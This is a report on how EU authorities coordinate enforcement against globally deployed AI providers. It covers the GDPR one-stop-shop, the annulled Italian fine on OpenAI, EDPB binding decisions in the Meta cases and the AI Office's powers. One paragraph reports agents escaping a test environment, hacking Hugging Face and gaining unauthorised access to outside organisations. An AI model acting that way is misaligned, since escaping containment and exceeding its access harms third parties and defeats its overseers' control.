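# How Decentralized Regulators Coordinate Enforcement Against Globally Deployed AI Systems

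## Who can act against an AI provider, and by what powers

Public authorities enforce AI law by investigating companies, ordering them to change their products and fining them if they refuse. Most of these authorities belong to one country, and their powers end at its border. But frontier providers, the companies that develop and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell access to their models over the internet, so a new feature or a dangerous fault can reach users in dozens of countries within hours. Whether national authorities can discipline such a company depends on the powers each of them holds and on how they share the work.

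Suppose a California company releases a chatbot to the public in all 27 European Union countries on the same day and stores what users type, including their names, their illnesses and their colleagues' failings. Storing this information counts as processing personal data, and every EU country has at least one independent authority that polices such processing. The law treats an authority as "concerned" if the processing substantially affects people who live in its country or if someone lodges a complaint with it. Data protection authorities in all 27 countries may therefore have a stake in the chatbot by the end of its first day.

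If a German firm builds the company's model into a tool for sorting job applications, a German product regulator also gains some authority over that tool. If a social network installs the chatbot, online platform regulators become involved too. Consumer law still applies in these cases, and countries outside the European Union have their own laws and authorities.

### Three European laws

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people when their personal data is used, and national data protection authorities enforce it. They can demand any information they need for their work, obtain access to a company's premises and equipment, and temporarily or permanently ban it from processing data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

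The AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from harm by AI. It covers both finished AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, also gave the Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems built by the same company as their underlying model. A frontier provider's own chatbot therefore falls to the AI Office, while the German recruitment tool stays with the German authority.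 Under Chapter XII of the European Union's AI Act, fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the same 3% ceiling for providers of general-purpose models.

The Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The Council of the EU, in *Digital Services Act*, lists its purposes as countering illegal content, tackling societal risks online and protecting users' fundamental rights. The Act matters for AI mainly when a chatbot or image generator is part of a platform. The European Commission is the main regulator of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the Union, and the country where a smaller platform is established supervises it. The largest services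 face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, these percentages come to €400 million under the GDPR, €600 million under the Digital Services Act, and €700 million for a practice the AI Act prohibits. The maximum for breaking the AI Act's rules on frontier models is €300 million, so a company that neglects the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon faces a lower maximum fine than one that breaks the basic principles of data protection. More than one of these laws can apply to the same conduct. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR and consumer law in force, but an authority setting a fine under the Act must take account of fines that other authorities have imposed for the same activity.

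### Jurisdiction and enforcement

An authority has jurisdiction over a provider when the law covers the provider's conduct and entitles the authority to rule on it. An authority with jurisdiction may still be unable to make the provider obey its ruling, especially if the provider is abroad.

EU law gives regulators broad jurisdiction over foreign companies, but collecting fines from them is harder. The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. The AI Act goes further, since it can apply to a foreign provider merely because someone uses its system's output in the Union. To collect a fine, an authority needs an office, a bank account or a travelling manager within its reach, or a foreign court willing to help. The GDPR requires the Commission and the national authorities to develop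 cooperation with countries outside the Union, but it does not guarantee that those countries will collect fines.

Clearview AI, an American company, shows how wide the gap can be between issuing a decision and enforcing it. The company gathers photographs of faces from the internet, more than 60 billion by its own count, and sells a search tool to police forces. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that has pursued Clearview since 2021, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined it roughly €100 million in total, and authorities also issued several bans. Clearview ignored these decisions rather than challenging them. It appealed only in Britain, where the argument was about jurisdiction. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the British case was about to return to a lower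 tribunal and that Clearview could still seek permission to appeal.

noyb is a party to this quarrel and chooses its words accordingly, but its next step is telling. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, on the reasoning that prosecutors can pursue individuals who might one day set foot in Europe. An organisation that still expected the fines to work would have had little reason to do that.

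Clearview is an extreme case, and its behaviour is a poor guide to how frontier providers with offices, staff and paying customers in the Union would act, because they have far more to lose by ignoring an order. It is a better guide to what may happen with a provider that offers a model from abroad and has no presence in Europe.

### Four ways to divide the work

When several authorities have jurisdiction over the same conduct, each can act alone. Clearview, for example, had no establishment in the Union, so the GDPR's rule for choosing a lead authority did not apply, and four authorities fined the company over the same kind of activity. None had to wait for the others, but each had to build its own case and could exercise its powers only on its own territory.

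Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, one national authority usually leads for a company with a base in the Union. The lead authority is that of the country where the company has its main establishment, meaning its central administration in the Union or, if another of its EU offices makes and carries out the decisions about data processing, that office. The lead authority investigates, drafts the decision and is the only authority the company has to deal with on its cross-border processing. Concerned authorities in other countries may object to the draft. If the disagreement persists, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles it in a binding decision. Ireland's authority leads for OpenAI, which set up its European base in Dublin during an Italian investigation.

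A company that can choose where to put its headquarters can, within limits, choose its lead authority. Critics of the one-stop-shop call this forum shopping. The company may be attracted by a lenient regulator, or by one that is slow or overworked.

Providers can't choose their regulator by choosing where to locate if a central body handles the case, as the AI Office now does for frontier models. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It didn't need any national authority's agreement, and no provider could have avoided the requests by moving from Dublin to Luxembourg. The drawback is that enforcement depends on one office's staff and priorities. Under the Digital Omnibus, a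 national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the Office's exclusive supervision can ask the Office to act, but the Office may take up to four months to say whether it will.

Regulators in legal systems that share no lead authority or central body have to rely on voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's *The cooperation framework under the Digital Services Act* lists administrative arrangements with Ofcom, the British media regulator, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner to work more closely on common problems and exchange information and expertise. Regulators can make such arrangements quickly and with counterparts in any country, but each still applies its own law and makes its own decisions, so a fine imposed in Britain remains a penalty under British law only.

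Real regimes mix these forms. The Digital Services Act puts the largest platforms under a central body and leaves the rest to the country where each is established. The AI Act divides supervision by product, so a model can fall under the AI Office while the tools that other firms build on it fall under national authorities.

### Four tests of enforcement

A large fine on paper is weak evidence that enforcement works. Four questions give a better measure, and an authority can do well on one and fail another.

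A regulator needs the power to compel information, because a provider knows what its model did in testing and outsiders mostly do not. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by the news outlet Euronews, says that both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Without the power to demand more, the Office would have had only what the companies chose to disclose. Divided enforcement adds a difficulty, because authorities cannot freely reuse information from one case in another. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus allow them to use information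 obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

Whether an authority can stop a harmful practice in time depends largely on whether it may order a temporary halt before finishing its investigation, and on how long that halt can last. Final decisions take a long time. For the largest platforms, Peers (2026) lists the steps under the Digital Services Act as requests for information, the opening of an investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision, with a chance for the company to settle by offering binding commitments. These steps protect the company's right to defend itself, and a regulator that skipped them would probably lose in court. The product stays available in the meantime, and Peers says the threshold for banning a platform altogether is very high.

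Companies can challenge sanctions in court, and under Article 101 the Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model provider. A sanction works only if it survives any challenge and the company then pays or changes its conduct. Clearview's European fines stood because nobody appealed, but they remained unpaid. The total of fines imposed is therefore a weak measure of deterrence.

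Finally, an authority can use its powers only if the law covers the risk at issue. The AI Act covers the gravest dangers of advanced models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control among them. Yet when the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, so the Act may not cover harm that begins when an agent breaks out of a test.

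### What data protection cases can tell about safety

Most of the evidence on these four questions comes from data protection. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its authorities have accumulated years of cross-border decisions, disputes and court cases. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on frontier models only on 2 August 2026.

The older record is good evidence about coordination, including how long authorities take to agree on a case, whether companies move to change their regulator, and what courts do with fines. These outcomes depend more on procedure, staffing and incentives than on whether a case concerns personal data or dangerous capabilities. There is no obvious reason why two national authorities would resolve a dispute faster because it concerns a language model. Even on coordination, the comparison is limited because frontier models now have a central supervisor, and the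 one-stop-shop does not apply to its cases. Irish delays under the GDPR are therefore a stronger warning for the parts of the AI Act that national authorities still enforce than for the AI Office.

The record of data protection enforcement is only indirect evidence of how enforcement would work for frontier safety. Unlawful data processing usually goes on for months or years and leaves victims who can complain, so a late decision can still end the practice and deter other companies. A model that helps an attacker cripple a power grid may produce no complaint until the damage is done, and a fine three years later would not undo it. Frontier safety also requires different skills, because judging whether a model could help make a pathogen takes experiments and specialists, while judging whether a company had a lawful basis for using personal data is legal work. A data protection authority that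 forces a chatbot offline shows that a national order can stop a frontier provider's product in one country, but it may have done so without anyone examining the model's capabilities.

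## How a lead authority is chosen, and how OpenAI's move to Ireland ended the Italian case

Article 55 of the GDPR gives each national authority power over its own territory. Article 56 makes an exception for companies established in the Union, so that one lead authority oversees their cross-border processing. Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 under Article 55. By the time it fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, the company had an Irish establishment, and an Italian court later annulled the fine because Italy no longer had jurisdiction under Article 56.

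### Articles 55 and 56, step by step

For a company with no establishment in the Union, Article 55 applies alone, as it did to Clearview AI. An establishment is a real and lasting presence, such as a staffed office, so having customers in a country is not enough. The company may have to appoint a representative in the Union, but appointing one does not give it a lead authority.

Once the company has an establishment in the EU, Article 56 applies to its cross-border processing. Article 4 defines this as processing through the activities of establishments in more than one member state, or of a single establishment if the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state or is likely to. A chatbot that a Dublin subsidiary offers to users across the EU meets the second definition.

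A company with several EU offices also has to show which of them is its main establishment. In an opinion of 13 February 2024, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, the Board tightened the test at France's request. The company's central administration in the Union counts only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. A European headquarters that only markets a product run from California would not qualify. OpenAI had only one office in the Union, and for such companies Article 56 refers simply to the "single establishment".

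Even when a company has a lead authority, Article 56 lets another country's authority handle a complaint that concerns only an establishment in that country or substantially affects people only there. Suppose the Madrid office of a Dublin-based company mishandles its own employees' records. Spain's authority may take the case, but it must first inform the Irish authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to handle the matter itself. Chatbot faults will rarely qualify, because they usually affect users in other countries too. Article 66 separately lets authorities take temporary measures in urgent cases.

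The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on these limits in June 2021, in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19). Belgium's authority had sued Facebook in a Belgian court over its tracking of internet users, although Ireland's authority was Facebook's lead authority. The Court held that competence normally belongs to the lead authority. Another authority may sue a company in its own national courts over cross-border processing only if one of the GDPR's exceptions gives it competence and it follows the cooperation procedures. An authority can also act if the lead authority has received the case and decided not to handle it.

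### When a company arrives in the middle of a case

The GDPR has no rule for a company that moves within the Union, or first sets up there, while an investigation is open. In April 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the Board when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), a company that creates a main or single establishment in the Union can use the one-stop-shop for a pending case as long as no authority has reached a final decision. The case then moves to the authority of the country where the company has settled. The earlier authority's work stays valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence it gathered and must cooperate with it.

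There were good practical reasons for this choice. Everyone can tell whether a final decision exists, which lowers the risk that two authorities claim a case or that none does. The new lead authority can also enforce its decisions because the company's office is on its territory. But such a late cut-off gives a company under investigation a long time to move. The Board knew this, wrote of avoiding forum shopping and forum "hopping", and required the company to prove that a new establishment was real and meant to last. That requirement rules out letterbox companies, but not a company that opens a genuine office in a country partly because it likes the regulator there.

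The Board wrote that the questions covered by its opinion "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts, such as running a service for months without a valid legal basis. A continuous one consists of several similar acts over a period. The Board did not say what should happen to a breach that ended before the company arrived, and the outcome of the Italian case depended on that omission.

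### Italy's order and OpenAI's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the company had no establishment in the European Union. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The bug may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, later fined OpenAI.

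OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish authority on 23 March, expecting it to inform the other authorities, and incorporated OpenAI Ireland the next day. The company was therefore treating the Irish authority as its regulator before it had an Irish subsidiary, and it created that subsidiary before Italy took any action. This makes it hard to describe the move to Ireland as an attempt to escape the Garante, whatever its later effect.

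On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order cited the lack of information for users, the absence of a legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers, and the lack of any check on users' ages. Because OpenAI had no lead authority, Italy could use its ordinary powers without relying on the emergency exception. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

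The Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had published an explanation of how it trained its models, created a form for objecting to the use of personal data or asking for its deletion, and given users a way to keep their conversations out of training. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and the service blocked anyone who gave an age under 13. ChatGPT became available again in Italy at the end of April.

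The product changes that the Garante obtained in four weeks are the strongest evidence in the case that one national authority can discipline a frontier provider. Some of them applied beyond Italy. The Garante had demanded an objection tool for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI offered its form to European users generally. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary published after the annulment, argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. Some of the changes were modest, though. A child could get past the age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct false statements about people.

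The Garante also wanted OpenAI to run a public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, using content the Garante had approved. By the deadline of 15 May, OpenAI had placed material in two newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one of them, put up a web page and prepared a video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand. The Garante objected within days, and the campaign was later the subject of one of the charges against the company.

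### The taskforce and the fine

Several other authorities opened their own investigations in spring 2023, including those of Spain, France, Poland and some German states. On 13 April the Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce to help them coordinate. The taskforce published preliminary views in May 2024, while the national investigations continued. It concluded, for example, that OpenAI should warn users that answers may be unreliable, but that the company must still keep personal data accurate. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the Board widened the group into a general AI enforcement taskforce when authorities began investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese provider.

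The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the Union. From that date, OpenAI Ireland provided ChatGPT to European users and contracted with them. Other authorities that had opened cases sent their files to the Irish regulator.

The Garante continued its case, receiving OpenAI's written defence in March and holding a hearing in April. In its decision of 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month information campaign. It knew that the Irish regulator was now OpenAI's lead authority and accepted that this regulator should handle breaches still under way. The Garante kept only the breaches it considered finished before 15 February.

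| Charge against OpenAI | When the breach ended, according to the Garante | Authority to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report the March 2023 leak to Italy | 23 March 2023 | Italy |
| Could not show it had chosen a legal basis for training before launch | 30 March 2023 | Italy |
| Gave people too little information about the use of their data | 30 March 2023 | Italy |
| Had no system for checking users' ages | 30 March 2023 | Italy |
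| Did not run the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | Italy |
| Produced false statements about people | Still continuing | Ireland |

In the Garante's view, this division left the Irish authority to decide whether "legitimate interest", a ground that can allow a company to use personal data without consent, can justify training a model on such data at all. This question mattered most to other AI companies. OpenAI had relied on legitimate interest, and the Garante punished it for failing to show that it had chosen that ground before the launch.

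OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign in court, but not the orders of 2023. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. Filing the challenge had already suspended the campaign automatically under Italian law. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI had put forward ten grounds, but the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, deals only with competence, so nobody has ruled on whether the launch of ChatGPT broke the law. The judge accepted that Italy had opened its case lawfully in January 2024, but held that the Garante should have sent the file to Dublin as soon as Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment, which happened about three weeks later.

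Since the GDPR does not cover a change of establishment during a case, the judge turned to Opinion 8/2019. The opinion is soft law, which does not bind courts, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, every pending case is transferred if there is no final decision yet, and the Garante had not reached one by February 2024.

The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing and continuous breaches, citing the sentence about its scope. The judge pointed out that the sentence included the word "mainly" and reasoned that the Board would not have used it if it had meant to exclude finished breaches. On this reading, the Board wrote "mainly" because a long-running breach is more likely to overlap with a company's move, but a move can also affect a case about a finished breach if the authority is still working on it.

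A further argument was that a court must decide whether an authority is competent before examining what the company did. Under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine the company's conduct to find out whether the breach had ended, and only then could decide whether the authority had been entitled to investigate it. That approach could also split one investigation between several authorities, as had happened here.

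The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs that act. The judge found this irrelevant because the GDPR had applied throughout. The facts had changed because OpenAI now had an establishment in the Union.

Finally, the judge found that none of the exceptions applied, presumably because ChatGPT's launch affected people across the Union, a €15 million fine is not a temporary measure, and there was no sign that Ireland had declined the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an Italian law firm's analysis, concludes that competence now depends on when the final decision is made, whatever the nature of the breach.

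The practical argument is the most persuasive part of the judgment, as the missing age checks show. The Garante dated the end of that breach to 30 March 2023, the day of its emergency order. It could equally be dated to late April, when OpenAI began asking users their age, or be considered ongoing, because typing in a date of birth verifies nothing. Each answer is defensible, and the choice between them would decide whether the Italian or the Irish authority had the case.

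The argument from "mainly" is weaker, because the Board could have included breaches that were not lasting without wanting the same rule for all of them. The same sentence of the opinion also supports Italy, because it makes a change of establishment relevant only if the company committed the infringement over a certain period. OpenAI's duty to report the leak expired on 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish subsidiary existed. The ChatGPT taskforce seems to have read the rule narrowly too. A footnote in its 2024 report, which the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary quotes, refers to transferring pending cases for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

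*Facebook Belgium* also gives Italy some indirect support. Part of that dispute concerned conduct from before May 2018, when the GDPR took effect and introduced the one-stop-shop. The Court of Justice allowed the Belgian authority to continue its existing court action over the older infringements under the earlier law, so it did treat conduct differently depending on when it occurred. The comparison isn't exact, because the law itself had changed in the Belgian case, and the Court of Rome relied on that difference when it dismissed the Garante's argument about timing.

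### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, published the first detailed criticism of the judgment in June 2026. In their summary of *Establish, Then Escape?*, they object that the court took competence away from Italy without showing that Ireland had received it. A lead authority is competent because the company has an establishment on its territory. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so Ireland may be unable to punish what the company did then. In that case, if every other authority lost its power in February 2024, no authority could punish that conduct.

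This argument is stronger than the summary suggests, because both kinds of cross-border processing defined in Article 4 of the GDPR involve an establishment in the Union. On a literal reading, OpenAI's processing in the winter of 2022 was not legally cross-border, since the company had no European establishment through whose activities it could take place, and Article 56 would never have covered it. The Garante did not make this point. Its decision described the processing as cross-border simply because it could affect people in several countries, and the court proceeded on the same basis.

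ADVANT Nctm instead argues that the case only moves to the Irish authority, which will presumably examine the charges. Opinion 8/2019 supports this view, since it provides that the transferred proceeding continues under the new lead authority and that the evidence remains usable. If the opinion removes Italy's competence over finished breaches, it should also give Ireland competence over them.

A non-binding opinion cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR withholds, so OpenAI could accept the transfer and then argue in an Irish court that the Irish authority has no jurisdiction over its conduct in 2022. OpenAI might well lose, and even if it won, the Irish authority would presumably keep its ordinary power under Article 55 over the launch as it affected people in Ireland. No court has tested this defence, so the gap is not yet established, but the defence is serious enough that any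 authority that fined OpenAI over the launch would have to plan for years of litigation. Christakis and Monga also treat the question as unsettled and suggest that the Court of Justice should answer it.

They illustrate the consequences with DeepSeek. The company has no establishment in the EU, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If it opened an EU office and obtained recognition one month before one of those authorities issued a fine, then under the Court of Rome's reasoning that fine and every other fine still in preparation would be invalid.

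In a hypothetical case, the Dutch authority plans to fine DeepSeek on 1 June for failing to report a leak the previous year and for an unlawful use of personal data that is still going on. On 1 May, Luxembourg's authority recognises a new DeepSeek subsidiary as the company's establishment.

The Dutch authority now has to send its whole file to the Luxembourg authority, which can pursue the charge over the continuing use of data, although the investigation may lose a year or two. The leak ended before the subsidiary existed, so DeepSeek can argue that the Luxembourg authority has no power over the leak. If the Dutch authority had issued its decision on 30 April, this objection would not have applied to either part of the fine. Under the Garante's approach, the Dutch authority would have kept the leak case and passed on only the continuing breach.

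Arranging this takes time because the office has to be genuine. OpenAI needed almost eleven months to get from incorporating its Irish subsidiary to recognition. If DeepSeek opened an office in Luxembourg, it could hardly keep arguing that EU law does not apply to it, and its European staff and bank accounts would come within the regulators' reach. But the Italian case took nineteen months from the emergency order to the fine. A provider that started setting up an office when the first investigation opened, and moved as fast as OpenAI did, would gain recognition well before an authority as slow as the Garante issued a fine.

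National authorities can respond by deciding faster, or by issuing separate decisions on simple charges such as an unreported leak. They can also use temporary measures, which are still available after the judgment. None of this helps much with a complicated charge that requires finding out how a company trained its model. If the authority rushes that decision, it is more likely to make errors that cause the decision to fail in court.

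### The files in Dublin

It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. The day after the ruling, it could not yet say whether it would, because the court had not released its reasons. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) reported that these became public on 28 May 2026. In June, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, as a possibility. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. A single judge at first instance issued the judgment, so courts in other countries can disagree with it.

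Ireland's Data Protection Commission has had files from other authorities since 2024, and the Garante ordered the accuracy charge transferred there in November of that year. It is not publicly known what the Commission has done with the Italian material. As of March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period. The commentary's author recalls an official from another country announcing, shortly after the Italian fine, that a decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon, but it never was.

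One Irish case about OpenAI has ended, and it gives some idea of what a transfer means for the complainant. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of their personal data, including any used to train its models, and for the legal basis for that training. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023.

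The Dutch authority sent the complaint to Dublin on 2 April 2024, about six weeks after Ireland became the lead authority. The Irish authority wrote to OpenAI on 25 September, and OpenAI answered the complainant three weeks later, just over a year after the complaint. Almost all of that time passed before the Irish authority asked the company anything.

OpenAI gave the complainant a copy of the personal data it held and explained in general terms how it trained its models. The complainant was still unhappy and objected to the use of their data for training. In November OpenAI replied that its training data had no index of individuals, but that it could search for a specific identifier and had not found the complainant's email address. It promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

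The Irish authority then asked the complainant to reply by a set date if they were not satisfied. It received no reply, so it treated the complaint as settled and therefore, under Irish law, as withdrawn. It closed the file on 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint.

The complainant got more from OpenAI through the settlement than they had alone, and the promise about future training was a real gain. But a settlement contains no finding on whether OpenAI broke the law, so the next complainant has no finding to rely on. The published record also lists no answer on the legal ground for training, the question the Garante had left to Ireland. Anyone who wanted to challenge the authority's handling of the complaint would have had to apply to the High Court in Dublin, even though the complaint began in the Netherlands.

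## How authorities settle disagreements over a case

An authority that hands its OpenAI file to the Irish regulator keeps some influence over the outcome. It remains a concerned authority, and Article 60 of the GDPR requires the Irish regulator, as lead authority, to share information with it and try to reach agreement. If they can't agree, Article 65 sends the dispute to the Board, which settles it by vote. But the Board can vote only after the lead authority has written a draft decision, and the GDPR sets no deadline for one.

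### From draft to final decision

Suppose the Irish authority finds that a chatbot provider misled users about what happens to their conversations and wants to fine it €20 million. Article 60 requires the authority to send a draft decision to the concerned authorities "without delay", but sets no deadline for doing so, and investigations of large companies often take years.

Once the draft is out, the concerned authorities have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", which means it must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the proposed measure complies with it, and clearly show how serious a risk the draft poses to people's rights. If the French authority wrote only that €20 million was too little, the Irish authority could reject the objection. A stronger objection would show that the provider earns €20 million from those conversations every week,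 so the fine would not deter it.

If no authority objects within four weeks, the draft binds them all. If one does, the Irish authority can accept the objection and circulate a revised draft, and the others then have two weeks to object again. Otherwise it must refer the case to the Board, even if only one authority has objected. The GDPR sets no deadline for choosing between revision and referral. In 2021, the Irish authority took more than four months to make that choice in a case against WhatsApp.

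The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If only the 27 national members vote, 18 votes are enough. If the Board has not reached that majority after two months, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie. The lead authority has one vote and no veto. No authority, including the lead, may decide the case while the Board is deciding.

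The Board rules only on the points that the objections raise. The lead authority then has one month to issue a final decision that follows the ruling. If the lead authority is Irish, the company receives an Irish decision and an Irish fine, even if Ireland argued against much of it. But if a complaint is rejected, the authority that received it issues the rejection, so a Dutch complainant can challenge it in a Dutch court.

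### What the Board changed in three Meta cases

The largest changes came in cases against Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

| Case | Time before the draft | Draft to final decision | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | 24 months | 8 months | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | 40 months | 15 months | €28–36 million | €210 million |
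| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | 22 months | 10 months | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland opened the WhatsApp investigation in December 2018 to find out whether the service told people clearly enough how it used their data. Eight authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision. In July 2021 the Board found additional breaches and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. It also told Ireland to recalculate the fine, taking account of the whole Facebook group's turnover and every infringement, not just the most serious. The Board left the amount to Ireland, which applied the Board's method and set the fine at €225 million.

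The advertising cases began with complaints in May 2018. Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent to use their data this way. Ireland accepted in its draft that a contract could serve as the legal basis, and proposed to fine Meta only for explaining this badly. Other authorities objected that people can use a social network without personalised advertising. In December 2022 the Board agreed with them and ruled that Meta could not rely on the contract. Ireland issued its decisions at the end of that month and announced them in January 2023. It fined Meta a further €180 million over Instagram and gave both services three months to find another legal basis.

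The Board's ruling on Meta is the best evidence that a vote can correct a lead authority. It removed the legal basis for the company's use of the data, whereas a higher fine for bad explanations would have let Meta continue once it had explained itself better.

The transfers case fits the idea of a lenient regulator less well. Ireland had concluded that Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States were unlawful and proposed to suspend them, but it considered an additional fine disproportionate. Four of 47 authorities objected (there are more authorities than the EU's 27 member states mainly because Germany has one for each of its states). In April 2023 the Board ordered a fine, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and told Ireland to make Meta stop storing the transferred data unlawfully. But the suspension, which Ireland had proposed without prompting,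 was the measure that threatened Meta's service. The European Commission approved a new legal framework for transfers in July 2023, before the suspension was due to begin.

The increase was smaller in the first dispute, about a data leak at Twitter, where the fine rose from a proposed maximum of €275,000 to €450,000 in 2020.

### How often the Board has to vote

By the end of 2025 the Board had settled nine disputes over draft decisions and issued two more binding decisions under the urgency procedure. Ireland was the lead authority in eight of the nine disputes, and France in the other.

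According to the European Data Protection Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), authorities issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop in 2025, none of which needed a binding decision. Mondaq notes that this was the second year in a row without one. Nine disputes would be less than 2% of the 2025 total alone, so their share of all final decisions since 2018 is even lower.

This figure overstates how well the authorities agree on the cases that matter, because most cross-border cases are small. The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission records 163 friendly settlements that went through the Article 60 procedure that year, and authorities in other countries have little reason to fight over these. They fought over the large platforms, most of which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

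The European Data Protection Board takes the lack of disputes since 2023 as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland may also have learned what its peers will accept and started proposing higher fines, or its peers may have tired of objecting. The TikTok decision in spring 2025 supports the idea that Ireland has learned what they will accept. Ireland fined the company €530 million for transferring data to China and ordered it to correct the transfers, and the other authorities agreed without a vote. If Ireland now writes its drafts with the Board in mind, Article 65 affects many more cases than the nine that reached a vote.

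However, agreement among the authorities does not protect a decision in court. *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (*The Irish Times*, 2026) reports that the Irish authority was reconsidering that order in June 2026.

### Can the Board order more investigation?

An objection to a fine is easy to act on, because the lead authority only has to change a number. An objection that the lead authority never examined the most serious allegation is harder to act on, because the concerned authorities have no file of their own on it and the Board does not investigate companies.

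This happened in the advertising cases and in a related one about WhatsApp. The complainants had also alleged that Meta used sensitive data, such as information about people's health or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Ireland had not investigated this allegation, so in December 2022 the Board told it to investigate and write new draft decisions on the results.

Ireland refused and sued the Board. It argued in a January 2023 statement, quoted in IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*, that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts". The objection was serious because the GDPR makes each authority independent, and an authority that must open investigations on the orders of its peers loses control over its staff and priorities.

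The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed all three Irish actions in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). An objection may concern whether a company broke the law, and the court held that this includes objecting that the lead authority's investigation was too narrow to determine that. The Board has to rule on every point in a valid objection, so it must be able to order the missing investigation. The lead authority still decides how to investigate and what to conclude.

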